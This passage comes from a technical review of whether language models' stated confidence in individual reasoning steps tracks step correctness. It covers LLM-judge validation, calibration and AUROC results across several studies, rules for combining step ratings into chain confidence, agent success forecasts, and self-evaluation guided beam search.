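To validate the judge, Theron tested it on 200 solutions from ProcessBench. It located 85 of 100 first errors exactly and passed 97 of 100 error-free chains. It was off by one step on nine of the 15 errors it misplaced or missed. Theron also marked 30 chains from his own experiment without seeing the judge's labels, and he agreed with the judge on the exact step in 28. With so few chains, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from 79% to 98%.

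These results are good, but the material was fairly easy. The ProcessBench sample came from GSM8K and MATH and left out the olympiad problems. The 30 hand-marked chains came from only two of the four models, and all 30 ended in wrong answers. A judge with the answer key therefore only has to find the error, not determine whether there is one.

Chains that reach right answers are a harder test for the judge, because it has to decide whether an error exists at all. Theron's analysis included about 2,050 such chains, and the judge reported an error in 231 of them. If it wrongly flagged 3% of the error-free chains, as it did on ProcessBench, about 55 of those reports would be false alarms.

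Gull and colleagues found a higher share of false alarms. Their judge, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, saw the reference steps and reviewed every step that the arithmetic program had passed. Engineering experts had labelled the same 300 solutions, which came from five models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The experts confirmed 64% of the judge's flags overall, but only 7 of the 15 flags in solutions with right answers. The program had already caught the most obvious slips, which left harder cases for the judge. Even together, the program and the judge found only 36% of the flawed steps in solutions with right answers. In a separate test on the 60 planted conceptual errors, none of four judges caught more than about a third.

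The experts didn't fully agree with each other either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.78 on steps and 0.97 on final answers.

### How a few bad labels distort the results

False alarms are most harmful when real errors are rare. Suppose a model writes 10,000 steps and 2% of them are wrong. Suppose also that a judge catches 85% of the wrong steps and flags 3% of the correct ones.

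| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 170 | 30 | 200 |
| Correct steps | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| All steps | 464 | 9,536 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 4.6% of steps as wrong, more than twice the true error rate of 2%, and only 170 of its 464 flags (37%) are real errors. A model that gave every step a 98% chance of being correct would be perfectly calibrated, but it would seem overconfident by 2.6 points when measured against the judge's labels.

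These labels distort measured discrimination far more. A model that gives every correct step a high rating and every wrong step a low one has a true AUROC of 1. Measured against these labels, its AUROC would be only 0.68, because most of the flagged steps are correct and have the same high rating as the unflagged ones. A researcher could easily conclude that the model was poor at finding its own errors.

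Someone who knows the judge's error rates can correct the overall figure. If m is the measured error rate, s the share of wrong steps that the judge catches, and f the share of correct steps that it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{true error rate} = \frac{m - f}{s - f} = \frac{0.0464 - 0.03}{0.85 - 0.03} = 0.02$$

The correction is sensitive to small errors in f, though. The formula gives a true error rate of 3.2% if the researcher assumes f is 2%, but 0.8% if they assume it is 4%. Validating a judge on 100 clean examples isn't enough to distinguish between these two values of f. The formula also doesn't identify which flags are false, so it can't correct the labels of individual steps.

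The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per chain or per step. Theron's judge wrongly flagged 3% of clean chains, which is about 0.6% per step for chains of five steps. With that rate in the example above, the judge would make 59 false flags instead of 294, and 74% of its flags would mark real errors.

Theron's experiment was also less exposed to this problem because more than half of the analysed chains contained at least one error. Real errors therefore far outnumber false flags, and label noise on this scale can't explain why the models' confidence hardly changed when they made a mistake.

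## Does stated confidence in a step match how often the step is right?

Stated confidence did not match how often steps were right in the most direct test so far. Theron had four open models work through problems from GSM8K and MATH, making eight attempts at each and rating each step as they wrote it. From 15,200 attempts, he kept the correctly formatted ones on problems that the model solved between 15% and 85% of the time. This gave him both sound and flawed chains from the same model. In total, 1,821 chains had no error, and 2,017 had a first error that a judge had located.

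| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 (14.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains with an error | 489 | 701 | 761 | 66 |
| Chains without an error | 675 | 613 | 436 | 97 |
| Average step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Average cumulative confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average cumulative confidence in error-free chains | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
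| First errors where cumulative confidence fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Matched correct steps with the same fall | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% |

Cumulative confidence should drop sharply at the first error, because the statement "all steps so far are correct" is false from then on. Mistral's cumulative confidence averaged 99.2% at the first error, compared with 99.8% in chains with no errors. Phi-4 is the largest of the four models and by far the best at these problems, but its ratings were the least useful for detecting errors. Across 57 errors that came after the first step, its cumulative confidence never fell by 10 points or more.

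Only Llama's cumulative confidence visibly reacted to first errors, falling by at least 10 points at 8.7% of them, about twice the rate at correct steps in the same position on the same problem. That is still too weak to use. Excluding the last step of each chain, Theron counted 44 such falls at Llama's first errors and 44 in its error-free chains. A program that sent Llama back after every fall would miss more than 90% of first errors and raise about as many false alarms in error-free chains as it caught errors.

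Theron also looked for a "confidence ratchet", in which a model doubts a wrong step and then quickly regains confidence as it builds on the mistake. He found no sign of one, since confidence recovered no faster after dropping at an error than after dropping in a sound chain of reasoning. Nearly all the data on this came from Llama, though, because the other models' confidence rarely dropped.

Confidence was just as high on either side of the marked error, so misplaced labels don't explain the flat ratings. Llama's cumulative confidence averaged 97.9% one step before the marked error, 97.2% at the error and 97.2% one step after it.

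High ratings at errors don't by themselves prove poor calibration, since even a well-calibrated model is sometimes wrong at 99%. Calibration also depends on how often the model is right, and the chain counts give a rough idea of that. Only 436 of Mistral's 1,197 chains, or 36%, were free of errors. If a typical chain had five steps and each was equally likely to go wrong, the chance *s* that a step was correct would satisfy

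$$s^5 = 0.36, \qquad s \approx 0.82$$

The same estimate gives about 86% for Llama and 90% for Qwen and Phi-4. Longer chains would raise these figures, but Mistral's would be only 90% even with ten steps. The models' ratings were between 95% and 100%, so on these problems they were overconfident by between 5 and 20 points per step. The problems are unusually hard for the models, because Theron left out problems that a model nearly always solved. On easier problems, the same flat ratings might be well calibrated.

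### How a step counter can pass for an error detector

Because Theron counted every step from the first error onwards as off-track, a step's number alone predicted off-track steps with an AUROC of about 0.7. For example, suppose one four-step chain is sound and another is off-track from step 3. Pairing the two off-track steps with the six good ones gives 12 pairs. The off-track step has the higher number in nine pairs and ties in two. With each tie counted as half, the step number alone scores (9 + 1) / 12 = 0.83. But if step 3 of the flawed chain is compared only with step 3 of the sound one, the score is 0.5 because the numbers are the same.

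For his same-position scores, Theron averaged the AUROC across positions, giving more weight to those with more steps.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step number alone | 0.692 | 0.708 | 0.739 | 0.706 |
| Cumulative confidence, all steps pooled | 0.508 | 0.600 | 0.526 | 0.502 |
| Cumulative confidence, same position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
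| Step confidence, same position | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.500 |

The adjustment lowered Llama's score from 0.600 to 0.561, so part of its apparent skill came from ratings that fell as the chain went on. Phi-4's score was exactly at chance. Removing the 231 chains that reached the right answer despite an error made no real difference.

The last row is somewhat unfair to the models because it counts valid deductions from a wrong number as errors. But the ratings at the first error, which don't have this problem, were just as high.

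Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recorded four models on longer tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat the same baseline, the step number. The models were also overconfident late in long runs, but averaging early and late ratings together hid this. A single score for step confidence can therefore mislead in either direction unless researchers also report results by step position.

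### Whether the written number hides something

Theron considers three explanations for the flat ratings. The model may be committed to what it has just written, it may be unable to check the step, or it may have some internal doubt that doesn't affect the percentage it writes. His experiment can't distinguish between them. It does show that these models can take a low rating into account, since they often change course when someone else writes one into their text.

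Small open models also give nearly constant ratings when asked about whole answers. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), between 87% and 97% of the numeric ratings were at the top of the scale. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, and any ability to separate right answers from wrong ones came from the few ratings below the top. Average confidence across the models still varied with question difficulty, which suggests that the models had some information about difficulty but their ratings reflected little of it.

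Examining a model's internal activations is a more direct way to test for hidden doubt. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) used arithmetic problems of two to four stages. They replaced one of the model's earlier answers with a wrong value, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and carried the error through to the later stages. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, to tell contexts with a planted error from clean ones. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen3-4B with and without extended reasoning.

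The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every model. It stayed above 0.91 on types of error that were not in its training data, so the probe had learned more than how to recognize the types of error it was trained on. The written ratings were far less informative. When Goel and colleagues required a confidence score, the scores clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both ends. Measures based on token probabilities did little better at detecting the planted error. Their best AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model.

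This supports the third explanation, but a planted error is easier to spot than a natural one. The model didn't generate the planted value and might have given it a low probability, whereas it gave its own mistakes enough probability to write them. A probe can also pick up a difference that the model doesn't use, so Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it when it answers.

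The probe also could not predict which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). An internal signal may therefore detect wrong steps almost perfectly and still not predict whether the final answer will be right.

### Rating facts instead of deductions

Written ratings do better when each step is a fact that the model recalls. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models*, used questions that combine two or three facts, such as whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model wrote each supporting fact in a fixed form (subject, relation, object) before answering. GPT-4.1 then marked these facts against the correct ones listed in the datasets, and it agreed with a human marker on 93% to 95% of a sample.

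The main test had 1,000 questions in Japanese, with a further 300 in English. Ishii and colleagues compared three ways of getting a confidence for each fact:

- **Written rating:** the model puts a number from 0 to 1 beside each fact as it writes it.
- **Token probability:** the researcher averages the probabilities of the tokens that make up the fact, using a geometric mean.
- **Repeated sampling:** the model answers ten times, and a fact's confidence is the share of the ten answers that contain it.

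The written ratings were badly overconfident. Phi-4's ratings had a calibration error of 0.51 on facts that were correct 46% of the time. If Phi-4 was overconfident at every confidence level, its ratings must have averaged about 97%, close to those it gave in Theron's experiment.

Ishii and colleagues then tried to repair the ratings with *temperature scaling*. This method turns each rating *p* into log-odds, divides by a number *T* that the researcher fits on labelled examples, and turns the result back into a probability:

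$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *T* = 4, a rating of 97% becomes 70% and a rating of 60% becomes 53%. High ratings change the most, but all ratings stay in the same order, so discrimination doesn't change. The table shows the calibration error before and after scaling. The last two columns show how well each method detected *spurious correctness*, a right answer that rests on at least one wrong fact. The score for each chain is its lowest rating.

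| Model and language | ECE, written ratings | ECE, repeated sampling | Detection AUROC, written | Detection AUROC, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, Japanese | 0.32 → 0.11 | 0.10 → 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Japanese | 0.30 → 0.13 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Llama-4-Maverick, Japanese | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4, Japanese | 0.51 → 0.33 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
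| GPT-4.1, English | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.82 |

Before scaling, repeated sampling was much better calibrated than written ratings for every model in the table. After scaling, written ratings were slightly better for every model except Phi-4. One possible reason is that scaling can't change a rating of exactly 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, unless the researcher caps it first. Scaling made the calibration of repeated sampling worse in most rows, which can happen when there is little miscalibration to correct and the correction was fitted to different questions.

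The highest detection score, 0.84 for Phi-4, came from repeated sampling, which measures how consistently the model repeats a fact and doesn't use stated confidence. Phi-4's written ratings scored only 0.62. For GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-4-Maverick, the two methods were nearly equal, so repeated sampling used ten times the computation for almost no improvement in detection. With either method, scoring the facts separately worked better than scoring the answer alone.

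Token probability had the lowest raw calibration error for GPT-4.1-mini on the Japanese questions, at 0.095, but it was poor at detecting spurious correctness. Its detection AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 across the three GPT-4.1 models, barely better than chance. A researcher who chose a method by its calibration error alone would have picked token probability despite this weakness.

### Why a fact may be easier to rate

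Both experiments tested Phi-4, which allows a rough comparison between facts and deductions. When Theron used the lowest cumulative rating in a chain to predict a wrong answer, Phi-4 scored 0.51. In the other experiment, the lowest written rating of a fact scored 0.62 at detecting spurious correctness. This gap is only weak evidence of a difference between facts and deductions, because the experiments also differed in what they predicted, their prompts and the difficulty of their questions.

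There are reasons to expect such a gap, however. A model that half remembers a fact often has several candidate answers. When asked for the pianist Don Shirley's birthplace, one model divided its samples among the United States, Berlin and New York City, and its resulting low confidence fairly reflected its knowledge. Even before the model recalls anything, an unfamiliar name can indicate that its answer may be wrong. A deduction offers fewer such cues. In 60 − 48 = 22, all the numbers are familiar and the statement looks like any correct subtraction, so the only way to find the mistake is to redo the calculation, which Theron's format left no room for.

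Facts are also more independent of each other than the steps of a calculation. A wrong date for Kurosawa's award doesn't make a wrong date for Tarantino's more likely, but if a calculation starts from a misread condition, every later line can look consistent with the misreading.

This advantage disappears when the model has learned the wrong fact, or one very close to the right one. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong facts that appeared in all ten samples and so received a confidence of 100%. In 49% of them, the model gave a number or date close to the correct one, such as 1873 for 1871. In another 38%, it confused similar names or things of the same kind, and in 10% it copied a detail from the question, such as naming the flower mentioned in the question as a city's flower. Sampling again doesn't help with these errors, because the model makes the same mistake each time.

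Low confidence in correct facts was often less serious than high confidence in wrong ones. Of 90 correct facts with low confidence, 27% had plausible alternatives, and 21% were exact dates or large numbers, where caution was reasonable. For 11%, the model had phrased the same fact in different ways, which the sampling method counted as disagreement.

### Forecasts of success during long tasks

Researchers have mostly studied the newer and larger models as *agents*, systems in which a model works through a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. During the task, researchers ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Its answer predicts the outcome of the task rather than rating the latest step.

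Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic model configurations 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and feature requests. After every tool call, the agent had to estimate its chance of resolving the issue within its budget of 70 calls. The researchers told it that accurate estimates mattered more than success on the task.

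All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues found that discrimination improved significantly between the estimates made after the first tool call and those made after the work in only four configurations: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with its reasoning turned off. Models that reasoned at length were no better at this than the others.

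The Sonnet models' discrimination between successes and failures rose and then fell during a run. At first, their confidence grew faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. But it kept growing on the failed tasks too, and late in the run the gap between the two groups had narrowed. Discrimination improved for several of the models after they submitted their work, when a final prompt asked how likely the edits were to have resolved the issue.

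*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidence moved the other way. The study used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and a separate session of the same model read the run so far and made the forecast.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
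| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Confidence fell for all three models, nearly as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error dropped from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last forecasts because its average confidence moved closer to the true success rate, but its ability to distinguish successful runs from failed ones stayed near chance. With only 100 tasks, most of the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

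The falling confidence could be due to the separate session, since a fresh reader might be more critical than the agent doing the work, or to differences from Barkan and colleagues' models, tasks and prompts. Neither group tried both arrangements on the same runs, so these explanations can't be separated.

Agents can give informative confidence ratings once they have finished. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. The agents stated their confidence at every step. AUROC averaged 0.85 at the last step, but was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through.

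Li and colleagues attribute much of this to *path switching*, where the agent drops one line of search and starts another. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of the longer and shorter runs combined contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. One agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence was 70% at the first search, fell to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, and rose to 95% after it found the right man. The low rating may have been a fair judgment of a search that was making no progress, but it counts as a bad forecast because the agent then switched to a better one.

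The timing fits this account. Up to the last switch, confidence had almost no correlation with success (below 0.15). Five steps later, the correlation had risen to 0.3–0.5. An agent that predicts success poorly in the middle of a task may therefore still judge its steps well, and one that predicts it better at the end may still be unable to identify the step where a failed run went wrong.

### The missing measurements on leading models

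Nobody appears to have published a comparison of stated step confidence with step correctness for the leading models of 2026. Kaddour and colleagues tested the models closest to these in strength, but they measured forecasts. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) includes ratings of whole answers to mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines individual steps, but it compares the certainty of the wording with the model's internal confidence rather than with whether the step is right.

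One obstacle is the shortage of labels for individual steps. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracks confidence through the chain but scores it against the final answer, because step labels were unavailable. Stronger models' steps are harder to label because their errors are rarer and take more skill to find. Many of these models also do part of their reasoning in hidden text, where outside researchers cannot ask for a confidence rating or check the steps.

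Existing results give little basis for guessing the answer. Going from 7 billion parameters to Phi-4's 14.7 billion brought no improvement in Theron's experiment, and in Barkan and colleagues' tests, models that solved more tasks were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would solve. But the much larger models that Li and colleagues tested could usually distinguish successful finished attempts from failed ones, which shows that a written percentage can be informative. Theron's near-chance scores are therefore good evidence about small models rating their steps as they write, but weak evidence about a leading model in 2026.

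## How should confidence in single steps add up to confidence in the whole chain?

Someone deciding whether to trust a solution usually needs one number for the whole chain. A program can calculate it from the step ratings, or the model can state it directly, like the cumulative confidence Theron's prompt requires. But even if a model rates each of ten steps at 95% and those ratings are perfectly calibrated, the chance that all ten are correct could be anywhere between 50% and 95%.

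### What the step ratings allow

The answer depends first on what a rating means. It could be the chance that a step is correct *if all the earlier steps are correct*. In that case the chance that the whole chain is correct is exactly the product of the ratings:

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_n$$

If the first step is correct in 95 of 100 ten-step chains, and the second is correct in 95% of those, about 90 chains are still free of errors. At the same rate, about 60 are free of errors after ten steps. This calculation doesn't assume that errors are independent, because each step's confidence rating already takes the earlier steps into account.

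A rating could instead be the chance that a step is correct whatever happened before it. The ratings then set only an upper and a lower limit:

$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{n} (1 - c_k)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(\text{all } n \text{ steps correct}) \;\le\; \min_k c_k$$

The upper limit holds because a chain can't be error-free more often than its least reliable step is correct. The lower limit holds because the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the steps' error probabilities. In the 100 chains, each of the ten steps is wrong five times, which makes 50 errors in total. If every error falls in a different chain, 50 chains are error-free, and if the same five chains contain all the errors, 95 are. If the errors are independent, about 60 chains are error-free, as before.

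Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show how far the product of the step ratings can be from the probability that the whole chain is correct. Suppose two steps are both correct when the coin lands heads and both wrong when it lands tails. A rating of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 25%, but the chain is correct half the time. If the second step is instead correct only on tails, the ratings and the product stay the same, but the chain is never correct.

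Theron's prompt has the model rate each step "taken on its own", which fits the second meaning better than the first. A programmer who plans to multiply the ratings should ask the model how likely each step is to be correct if all the earlier steps are correct.

### Product, minimum, mean and last rating

*End-to-End Chatbot Evaluation with Adaptive Reasoning and Uncertainty Filtering* (2026) describes a system that multiplies a model's step ratings and sends a case to a human reviewer if the product falls below a threshold. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) defines three other rules: take the lowest rating, the average, or the last one. The table applies all four rules to two ten-step chains. In the second, the model doubts one step in the middle.

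| Rule | Ten steps at 95% | Nine steps at 99%, one at 50% | When it gives the chance that the whole chain is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 60% | 46% | Each rating assumes the earlier steps are correct, or errors are independent |
| Minimum | 95% | 50% | Every error falls in a chain where the weakest step is also wrong |
| Mean | 95% | 94% | Only if all the ratings are equal and all the errors fall in the same chains |
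| Last rating | 95% | 99% | The last rating already covers all the earlier steps |
| Limits for unconditional ratings | 50% to 95% | 41% to 50% | |

The mean estimates the share of steps that are correct, not the probability that they all are. In the second chain the mean is 94%, although the probability that every step is correct is at most 50%. The mean can therefore hide serious doubt about one step when the chain has many easy ones.

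If every step after an error counts as wrong, the last step's rating can serve as the confidence in the whole chain, because each rating already reflects confidence in that step and all the steps before it. Multiplying such ratings would count the early doubts again at every later step.

None of these rules directly estimates the chance that the final answer is right. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that multiplying the step confidences to get this chance also assumes that the answer is right exactly when every step is. Some flawed chains still reach the right answer, so even a perfect estimate of the chance that a chain has no errors would be lower than the chance that its answer is right.

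### Models don't combine their own ratings

In the pens example, the step ratings were 98%, 98%, 96% and 97%. Their product is 89%, but the invented model gave a cumulative confidence of 96%. Real models do much the same. In Theron's experiment, cumulative confidence at the first error was on average within half a point of step confidence for all four models. It exceeded the product of the step ratings so far by 9.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 for Phi-4 and 0.6 for Mistral-7B.

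Mistral and Phi-4 had small gaps because their step ratings were so close to 100% that multiplying them changed almost nothing. This doesn't mean they were better at combining probabilities. Qwen's step ratings were nearer 95%, so a few steps brought the product down to about 86%, while its cumulative confidence stayed at 95%.

Whether this breaks the laws of probability depends on what the ratings mean. If each step rating assumes that the earlier steps are correct, cumulative confidence must equal the product of the step ratings, and the models are inconsistent. If the ratings don't assume this, cumulative confidence can be as high as the lowest step rating so far. But confidence that high is justified only when errors are concentrated in the same few chains, and nothing suggests that the models' ratings were based on such a pattern. Theron's interpretation is that the models simply repeat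 the step rating.

Qwen's cumulative confidence rose slightly, by half a point on average, from the step before the first error to the error itself. A rise can be reasonable when a later step confirms an earlier one, but here the later step was wrong.

A program could multiply the single-step ratings itself instead of using the cumulative ratings, but that wouldn't have helped much. For Mistral, the product would still have averaged about 98.6% at the first error.

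### What happens when a program multiplies real ratings

Multiplying the confidence in each step makes overconfidence grow. If a model rates every step at 95% and 80% of the steps are correct, the gap is 15 points per step. Over four independent steps, the product is 81% but the true chance that all four are correct is 41%, a gap of 40 points. Lin and colleagues found an effect of this size when they had a model answer unrelated questions in groups of four. The calibration error was between 0.16 and 0.20 for single answers and between 0.36 and 0.53 for the product.

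When errors tend to occur together, multiplying the success rates of single steps gives too low a figure for the whole chain. Lin and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in which a planning program can check whether an action moved the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the true success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but the actual chance of 20 good steps in a row was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. Part of the gap arises because some tasks are harder than others, but a weak link between errors remained when the researchers compared repeated runs of the same task.

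In the question-answering experiment, overconfidence mattered far more than correlation between errors. Errors were measurably correlated in only one of the four set-ups, where overconfident ratings shifted the product by 47 points and the correlation shifted it by 5.

In 2023, Xiong and colleagues tested two prompts on GPT-3.5, now an old model. One was an ordinary step-by-step prompt, which asks for a single confidence rating at the end. The other was their multi-step prompt, which asks for a rating at each step, and they multiplied those ratings to get a confidence for the whole chain.

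| Task | ECE, one rating | ECE, product | AUROC, one rating | AUROC, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Working out dates | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Multi-fact questions (StrategyQA) | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Professional law | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Business ethics | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Calibration improved on three tasks and got worse on two, and the average barely moved. A likely reason is that multiplying the step confidences lowers the overall confidence even when it isn't too high. GPT-3.5 answered only about half of the law questions correctly, so almost any reduction helped. With the multi-step prompt it solved 76% of the GSM8K problems, but four steps at 90% confidence would multiply to only 66%. Discrimination improved on three tasks, most of all on dates. But accuracy on dates also fell from 73%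 to 64%, so the two prompts produced different solutions as well as different ratings.

A product can also rank chains well simply because it tracks their length. It shrinks with every step rated below 100%, so long chains get low scores. On ALFWorld, the running product predicted success with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B, much better than the agents' direct forecasts (0.53 and 0.29, the second worse than chance). But the step number alone scored 0.76 and 0.77, because failing agents tend to keep going until they run out of steps, so the product may have reflected little more than the number of steps. It did add something on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. Most runs there took exactly three steps, and the product scored 0.63 for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.56 for the step number.

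The choice of rule also affects which step the model identifies as wrong. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B to rate each claim in a solution, using only the final answer as feedback. One copy's reward depended on the product of its ratings and the other's on the minimum. Ten claims rated 80% have a product of about 11%, so the first copy could give a wrong solution a low score without identifying the wrong claim. The second copy had to rate at least one claim at 11% to give the solution the same score.

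The results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, fit this account. The product gave better calibration for whole solutions, with an error of 0.17 compared with 0.22 for the minimum. For single claims, which GPT-5 marked as right or wrong, the copy trained on the minimum did better, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.74 for the product.

### The lowest step rating or one overall score

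A simpler alternative is to ask for a single score for the whole solution. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) compared this with taking the lowest step score. A fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model solved GSM8K problems with a calculator, in about five steps each. It also answered questions about passages in CoQA conversations, which averaged 13.5 questions each, with every answer counted as a step. The table gives the AUROC for telling fully correct responses from those with an error.

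| Who gives the scores | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, lowest step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, lowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver, in writing | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, prompted | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, trained to score | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |

Step scores helped every scorer on the conversations. The solver got 81% of single answers right but only 16% of whole conversations, so a whole score had to reflect one or two mistakes among a dozen good answers. Each answer can also be checked against the passage without much reference to the others. (Independent errors would leave only about 6% of conversations of average length fully correct, another sign that errors cluster.)

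Mathematics is different because the steps build towards one result. GPT-4.1-mini did much better when it scored the whole solution, perhaps because it could solve the problem itself and compare the answers. Scoring one step at a time also makes it harder to notice an error that shows only later, such as a misread condition.

The solver's own ratings were close to chance on GSM8K under both methods. With step ratings, no threshold could catch more than 10% of the faulty solutions without flagging every solution. At least 90% of the faulty solutions therefore had the top rating on every step, and no rule for combining step ratings can separate them from sound solutions with the same ratings.

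Even when ratings vary, one overconfident rating can hide an error. In the pens example, the wrong subtraction happened to have the lowest rating, 96%. If the model had rated it 99%, the minimum would have been the 97% for the final division, which is valid. The product would have risen from 89% to 92%, so the higher rating for the wrong step would have made the whole chain look safer. The minimum identifies the wrong step only if that step is rated lower than the correct ones.

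The minimum is also sensitive to occasional low ratings on correct steps. If a model randomly gives 5% of correct steps an unjustifiably low rating, a program that flags any chain with a low rating will flag 23% of sound five-step chains and 51% of sound 14-step chains. The trained scorer worked on the longer conversations because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones well. It is an external verifier trained on labelled examples of the same tasks, so its 0.952 shows what good step scores can achieve but doesn't show how well a model can rate its own steps.

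The difference was clearest for right answers reached through wrong steps. Mavi and colleagues found 60 of these among 879 GSM8K solutions. The trained scorer flagged 22 of them when it scored whole solutions and 36 when it scored individual steps. The solver's own ratings flagged three when it rated whole solutions and none when it rated individual steps.

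## Can a model's own step scores guide the search for a solution?

A program can use step ratings while the model is still writing a chain of reasoning, to choose which of several possible next steps to keep. This is easier than using the ratings to decide whether to trust an answer, because the scores don't have to show how likely a step is to be correct, as long as the better step gets the higher score.

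Majority voting is a simpler alternative to guided search. The model writes many complete chains of reasoning independently, and a program takes the most common final answer. Because voting needs no step scores, a search that uses them is worthwhile only if it gets more answers right with the same amount of computation.

### Beam search with self-evaluation

*Beam search* extends several partial solutions side by side and drops the weakest after every step. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*, had the model score the steps itself. In their mathematics experiments the model wrote its reasoning as a short Python program, with one line per step, and a computer ran the program to get the answer. Each round works as follows:

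1. The model starts with *k* partial chains and samples *n* possible next steps for each, which gives *nk* candidates.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, judges whether each new step is "(A) Correct" or "(B) Incorrect". The program records the option probability *C*, the probability of "A".
3. The program combines *C* with the generation probability *P*, which is the probability the model gave to the step's text when writing it. It multiplies the result into the chain's score.
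4. The program draws *k* survivors at random, favouring high scores, and the next round starts from these.

The score of a chain *s* after *t* steps is

$$E(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} C_i^{\lambda}\, P_i^{\,1-\lambda}$$

The weight λ runs from 0, where only the generation probability counts, to 1, where only self-evaluation counts. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout. (Their main equation swaps the two exponents, but their analysis and appendix use the form above.) The chance of drawing a chain depends on its score and a temperature τ:

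$$\Pr(s) = \frac{e^{E(s)/\tau}}{\sum_{s'} e^{E(s')/\tau}}$$

As τ approaches 0, the program simply keeps the *k* highest scores. A higher temperature gives weaker chains more of a chance.

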